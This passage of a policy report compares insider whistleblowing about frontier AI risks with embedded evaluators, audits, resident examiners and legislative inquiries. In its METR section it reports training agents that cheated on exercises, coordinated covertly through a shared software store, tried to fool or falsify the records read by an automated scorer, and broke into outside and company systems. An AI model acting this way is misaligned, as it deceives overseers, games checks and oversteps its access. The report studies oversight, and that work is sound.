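| The same, with better screening | 1,000 | 73 | 24 (33%) | 21 |

The last column is pessimistic because it assumes the office chooses reports at random, whereas a sensible office would rank them. Still, a law that widens protection without adding staff could leave the public less safe. A modest improvement in screening would nearly solve this problem.

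The office would struggle to learn from its mistakes. In the original example, screening rejects 436 reports, four of which are serious. If a supervisor reread 50 of the rejected reports, chosen at random, she would probably find none of the four and might conclude that the screening was working perfectly.

The harm a false report does depends mostly on how far it gets in an agency's process. The two people who sent the SEC 12,000 tips probably took up less staff time than 12,000 different people would have, because staff can recognise a familiar sender. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than their chance of succeeding. If agencies often punished companies because of false reports, companies would expect a penalty whether or not they obeyed the law, and would have less reason to obey it. An agency can largely prevent this by treating a report only as a reason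 to look for evidence.

Bad faith is harder to recognise than error, and motive is a poor test of it. At least a third of the whistleblowers on Beri and Baker's list of notable cases seemed to hold a grudge, but their information was good enough to put them on the list. An office that dismissed people with grudges would therefore lose some important reports, though these cases do not show that such people are usually right. Knowingly lying to federal officials is already a crime. The SEC can also permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. An AI office that paid no rewards would attract fewer such claims, but it might receive more forgeries, since anyone can now use an AI model to produce convincing test logs. Investigators would need the company's own records to tell forged logs from real ones.

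### Where finance is a poor guide

Most of the numbers on insider reports come from finance, where a regulator can estimate how much investors have lost and start with the largest cases. A dangerous AI model may not have harmed anybody yet, so an official comparing a report about biological weapons with one about careless monitoring would have to judge how likely each disaster was. Experts could reasonably disagree about that.

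Financial investigators can check a company's account with banks, clearing houses and trading partners. Evidence of a skipped AI safety test may exist only on the developer's servers, so an AI office would depend more on the insider and on its own legal power to demand records. It would also need to work faster. An SEC case can take several years and still recover the money, but an investigation of an unsafe model may be useless if it finishes a month after release.

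Success is also difficult to measure. The SEC can tell Congress how much money it has collected. An AI office that persuaded a company to fix a model before release could not prove that it had prevented a disaster, and legislators deciding its budget might conclude that it had achieved nothing. It could publish how many reports led a company to repeat a test, close a security hole or change its monitoring, but those figures would be easier to inflate than the amount of money collected.

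Nuclear regulation is a better model in most of these respects, because the NRC investigates hazards that have not hurt anyone. But NRC inspectors can check what they find against a licence, while officials investigating an AI company often have only the company's own safety framework to check against.

### The offices that would receive AI reports

The European Commission's AI Office is the best prepared. Its online tool, open since November 2025, encrypts reports and accepts them in any official EU language. Insiders can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, so investigators can ask for a date or document missing from the first report. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including technical specialists, although many work on matters other than the safety of the most capable models.

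It also has the strongest powers. From August 2026, under the AI Act's original timetable, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But an engineer in California may not think of reporting to a European regulator, or may doubt that European law would protect her if she did.

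California divides the reports between two offices. The attorney general receives employees' reports under SB 53 and has lawyers and investigators who are used to handling confidential evidence. The Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports and must also give the public a way to report incidents. It specializes in disaster planning and is still learning about AI. Neither office has a large team that can test a frontier model.

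If an employee tells the attorney general about a breach that her company never reported to the Office of Emergency Services, the company may have broken the law, but an official would have to see both records to notice. Under SB 53, the two offices may share reports with other state agencies and should first consider the risk to trade secrets and security, but they are not required to compare their reports with each other.

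No federal office has clear responsibility for insider reports about AI. The Commerce Department's AI centre has the most relevant skills, but it might hesitate to pursue a report if doing so could lead a company to stop volunteering its models for testing. The SEC can act if a company has misled its investors, and members of Congress can ask questions and attract attention. Senator Grassley's bill would let employees complain to the Department of Labor about retaliation, but it would not create an office to investigate the dangers they reported.

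| | EU AI Office | California attorney general | California Office of Emergency Services | US Commerce Department's AI centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for insiders | Anonymous online tool | Receives reports that SB 53 protects | Incident reports from companies and the public | No statute gives it one |
| Technical skill | Some specialists in general-purpose models | Mainly legal | Mainly emergency planning | Experienced model testers |
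| Handling of reports | Encrypted, with a secure inbox for questions | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | No set procedure for insiders' reports |
| Power over developers | Can demand documents, require changes and fine | Can investigate and seek fines of up to $1 million per violation | Can pass reports to other officials | Relies on voluntary agreements |

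The Institute for Law & AI wants a designated office or hotline for insiders' reports. It points out that federal laws on railways and road transport already direct agencies to set up a process for reporting security problems.

Such an office could be small. If each of the 64 investigations in the earlier example occupied two specialists for three weeks, the office would need about eight full-time investigators. If reports doubled, the resulting 121 investigations would need about 16. A national government could easily afford their salaries, but it would have more trouble hiring people who could otherwise work at the companies they investigate. AI models could do some of the first reading, provided the office did not send reports about a developer through that developer's own systems.

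The office would also need a legal right to obtain records and question staff, and a way to reach someone who can delay a release when the danger is urgent.

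## Whether inspectors, audits and official inquiries would do as well

The argument's last premise is that no source with fewer drawbacks would give governments the information insiders can. The main alternatives are outside evaluators, auditors, resident government examiners and legislative inquiries. Their obvious advantage is that nobody has to risk a career to start them. Some AI companies began letting outsiders work in their offices in 2026, so there is now some evidence of what such people find.

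### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator is an independent body that a developer allows to test its models or examine its practices. Until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and that testing the model cannot reveal these. Apollo markets itself as an evaluator of the kind the paper calls for, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the facts of the breach support it, since about 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

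METR had already seen some unreleased models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). California's officials receive only summaries of how companies use such models.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The arrangement began in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it would let the evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

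EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, sets out the terms. The six have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what it removed.

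OpenAI followed in November with pilots involving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilots much more restrictive. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

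The four pilots differ a good deal. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this pilot looked more like contract work than oversight, though he welcomed the programme as a whole.

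Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found something alarming in an internal model, neither the public nor a government reading the published report would learn of it.

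The rules on conversations with staff matter most for a comparison with insider disclosure. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, bar Apollo from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. There is a fair reason for the rule, since employees can be wrong and a published report will look authoritative. But the facts that only employees know were often never written down, such as what an executive said when a tester asked for more time. Those facts are the hardest to establish independently, and OpenAI can keep them out of the report by declining to confirm them.

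Even so, access can reveal things without anyone taking a risk. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version of the report, which was less confident (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was not false, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the company's evidence justified. METR could correct that impression because Anthropic had given it the private version.

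### What METR could establish about the breach

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the best test so far of what outsiders can find. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did and why.

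OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Agents stuck on exercises that were impossible by mistake looked for ways to cheat, found a shared software store where they could leave messages, and used it to organise. They soon worked out how to generate the right answers, but believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they put much of their effort into fooling the scorer or falsifying the record. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and METR concluded that its main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents expected.

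An insider probably could not have supplied this account, because no employee had been watching. METR drew it from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

The investigation also had clear limits. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. This scope left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and its plans for fixing them. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. They had to request data because they could not search the company's systems directly.

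The company's choice of transcripts affected what the investigators believed. On their first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, picked by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes one of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that their understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" once they had the fuller data. OpenAI deserves credit for providing it, but if the company had stopped after the second visit, METR would have published a less accurate report without knowing what it had missed. There was also too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the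 models involved in the attack.

None of the seven questions was about whether anyone had warned OpenAI beforehand. The two employees' reported complaint about monitoring became public only after METR's report. The investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth and did learn of events outside the agreed dates. Several researchers said the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. But METR had agreed not to assess the safeguards, so it had no reason to ask who had complained about them.

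METR's work also depends on good relations with the companies, and it wrote that it was aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. That awareness affected "judgment calls" in the drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence to restrain a company at all. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client would normally have to step aside. His criticism of METR's power is reasonable, but METR's reports have embarrassed both companies, which a captive evaluator would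 have tried to avoid. His more serious point is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

### Audits and resident examiners

A law could remove that weakness by requiring companies to admit inspectors. California has moved towards this since its laws on verification organisations and AI auditors were signed in September. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered officials to put both laws into effect sooner and gave a group of experts two months to recommend further changes. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) lists proposals for them to consider. One would require frontier developers to keep an independent verification organisation on site for regular audits. Another would have such an organisation verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file. A third would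 widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like the Hugging Face attack.

These changes would need new legislation, and how well they worked would depend largely on who picks the verifier. If the company does, a verifier that hopes to be chosen again next year has much the same reason to be gentle as METR had.

Audits are also limited by the company's records, whoever the auditor is. An auditor compares those records with a standard, which works well for checking whether the company ran every test it promised, but badly when the records are incomplete or wrong. In the fraud examiners' survey, tips uncovered far more cases than internal audit did, although businesses have audited their accounts for far longer than anyone has audited AI safety. The comparison understates the value of audits a little, because the figures don't include the frauds that audits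 deter.

Amodei cited banking as the precedent for embedded evaluators, and Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps teams of examiners at the largest banks year-round. The comparison makes the AI arrangements look stronger than they are, because a bank examiner works for the government, has a legal right to the bank's records and stays whether or not the bank likes her findings.

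Even with those powers, resident examiners have missed a lot. The OCC had about 65 of them at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in the bank's London office built up positions that lost roughly $6 billion. A Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left important data about the traders' unit out of its routine reports, and that the OCC learned the size of the trades from the newspapers. The examiners could get almost anything they asked for, but nobody had told them to ask about that unit.

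Wells Fargo staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not requested. The OCC's own review later found that its examiners had known by early 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the bank's sales incentives, but had not followed them up properly. The OCC fined the bank in 2016.

Federal AI proposals mostly rely on paperwork and would not put government examiners inside companies. The July House bill relies on audits and transparency reports. In October, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed reporting duties for companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Contractors would have to tell the Defense Department about their security practices, who can access their models' weights, and "concerning" behaviour such as unprompted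 autonomous actions. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability. They would also certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

That would give the Pentagon more detail than California receives, but only about its own suppliers. The bill might not cover Anthropic, because the Pentagon left the company out of the agreements it made with eight others in May. The information would still come from managers. The bill is called the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, and Banks says one of its aims is to stop insider threats. A contractor could easily respond by watching its employees more closely, which would make some of them less willing to report anything.

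### Legislative inquiries

Legislators can ask about anything, including what executives knew. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into OpenAI's handling of the breach. In a letter to Altman, quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026), he alleged that OpenAI knew by May that its agents were using unsanctioned message boards. He also alleged that on 26 June the agents discovered how to gain administrator access to the company's software store, and that between 4 and 7 July OpenAI's leaders had the compromised server rebuilt and approved restarting the tests "without understanding what the agents were doing".

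The letter shows how an inquiry builds on other sources. OpenAI had already disclosed the message boards at a security conference and had told METR about the administrator access. Hawley connected the dates and demanded an explanation from the people in charge, which METR's terms did not allow it to do. Senator Blumenthal's request for a list of earlier escapes similarly began with an OpenAI employee's remark to a magazine.

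A company can decline to answer a legislature that lacks the power to compel it. METR examined how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research and found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence, and on 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, wrote to ask why. The company's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She refused to provide the full report, saying the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify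 METR's work".

The refusal shows why embedded evaluators only partly answer the argument for insider disclosure. Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between what it knows and what evaluators know, but if evaluators are not allowed to pass on the evidence they read, the government still lacks much of that information. Officials have to trust METR's conclusion, which is better than trusting only the company's but would not help them check a calculation or investigate a particular project.

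An inquiry with full legal powers can do much better, but slowly. The Senate subcommittee that investigated JPMorgan's losses obtained tens of thousands of documents, including recordings of traders' phone calls, and published a detailed account in March 2013, most of a year after the money was lost. A similar report on an AI model might appear after the company had replaced the model several times.

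### How the sources compare

The table compares insider disclosure with the alternatives. The entry for evaluators describes the voluntary arrangements of late 2026. The entry for resident examiners is based on the assumption that they would have powers like those of bank examiners. Nobody yet has such powers over AI companies.

| | Who chooses what is seen | How early a problem appears | Undocumented facts | Cost to the company | Cost to the individual |
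|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Mostly the company | During training, if the evaluators are already there | Staff may share them, but OpenAI's terms restrict publication | Staff time, computing and wider access to secrets | Low, unless the company punishes staff for talking |
| Independent audits | The auditor, within an agreed standard and the records | At the next audit | Seldom | Fees and preparation | Low |
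| Resident government examiners | The examiners, within the law | At any time, if they know where to look | Only if staff speak freely | Constant demands on staff | Low, with the same exception |
| Legislative inquiries | The company, unless it faces a subpoena | Usually after the harm | Yes, if witnesses testify | Lawyers and bad publicity | High for a witness who still works there |
| Insider disclosure | The employee, from what her job lets her see | As soon as an employee notices and decides to report | Yes | Low if the report is confidential and accurate | Possibly her job, shares and career |

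Insiders had a strong timing advantage in the Hugging Face case. Two employees reportedly raised the monitoring problem months before the attack, whereas METR arrived 18 days after the attack on 11 July, and Hawley wrote in September. An evaluator already working at OpenAI in May might have done as well as the employees. But one of OpenAI's own teams saw message board activity that month and the tests continued, so an evaluator who noticed it would also have needed someone outside the company to tell.

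Whether another source is less burdensome than insider disclosure depends on who bears the burden. A confidential report places almost no burden on an honest company, but the employee who makes it can lose millions of dollars. Inspection spreads the burden across the company and, if the government pays the examiners, taxpayers. A legislator who cares about the total burden might prefer inspections that take a few thousand hours of staff time to a disclosure that ruins one person's career, particularly if the inspections produce more information.

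### Protection as a backstop

Some people think regular inspection should be the government's main source of knowledge about AI risks, with whistleblower protection as a backstop for the cases inspectors miss. Inspection treats every developer alike, whereas disclosures come only from companies where someone is brave or angry enough to speak up. It also continues when nobody has a complaint, so officials can learn that a company is behaving well. Inspectors can also examine work that AI agents did with no employee watching, as METR's reconstruction of the breach from logs shows.

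Regular inspection is best at finding lapses that happen often. Suppose a company carries out 400 test runs in a quarter and an inspector examines 20 of them at random. If the company fails to monitor a tenth of its runs, the inspector has an 88% chance of finding at least one unmonitored run. If only two runs went unmonitored, the chance is about 10%. Now suppose an employee says that the lapse happened in a particular week, when the company carried out 40 runs, including those two. By examining 20 runs from that week instead, the inspector raises the chance to 76% with no more work.

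The opposing view is that inspectors need such tips and employees who can speak to them freely. The JPMorgan case supports this view, because 65 examiners with legal access overlooked a unit that nobody had pointed out. So does the Hugging Face case, in which skilled investigators had the company's cooperation but did not report the earlier warnings. The terms of their investigation partly explain this, and an inspector without those limits might have asked about warnings. But unless somebody had written the warnings down, she would have had to learn of them from the employees who gave them or the executives who received them.

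The facts of the October dismissals at OpenAI are in dispute, but whether or not the company punished Korbak for talking to METR, the next employee METR wants to interview has a reason to be guarded. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak openly to evaluators, but that doesn't give them a legal right to do so. Protecting honest answers to an evaluator's questions would therefore help inspectors as well as insiders.

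Wells Fargo is a difficult case for advocates of either inspection or insider disclosure. The bank had resident examiners, and they had hundreds of complaints from insiders, yet employees continued to open unauthorized accounts for years. Combining the two sources does not help if examiners fail to act on what they hear, but it makes the failure easier to identify afterwards because the regulator cannot claim it did not know.

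The backstop view would be much stronger if California required independent verifiers on site, gave them access that the company could not withdraw, and let them report in full to the state. The verifiers might then find most lasting weaknesses without whistleblowers. No American frontier developer works under such a rule yet, so evaluators depend on companies' permission, and employees are the only people inside who can take a concern to the government without that permission. Even a strong inspection system would probably need employees' reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors on site and legal powers that AI evaluators lack, and it still receives hundreds of allegations a year.
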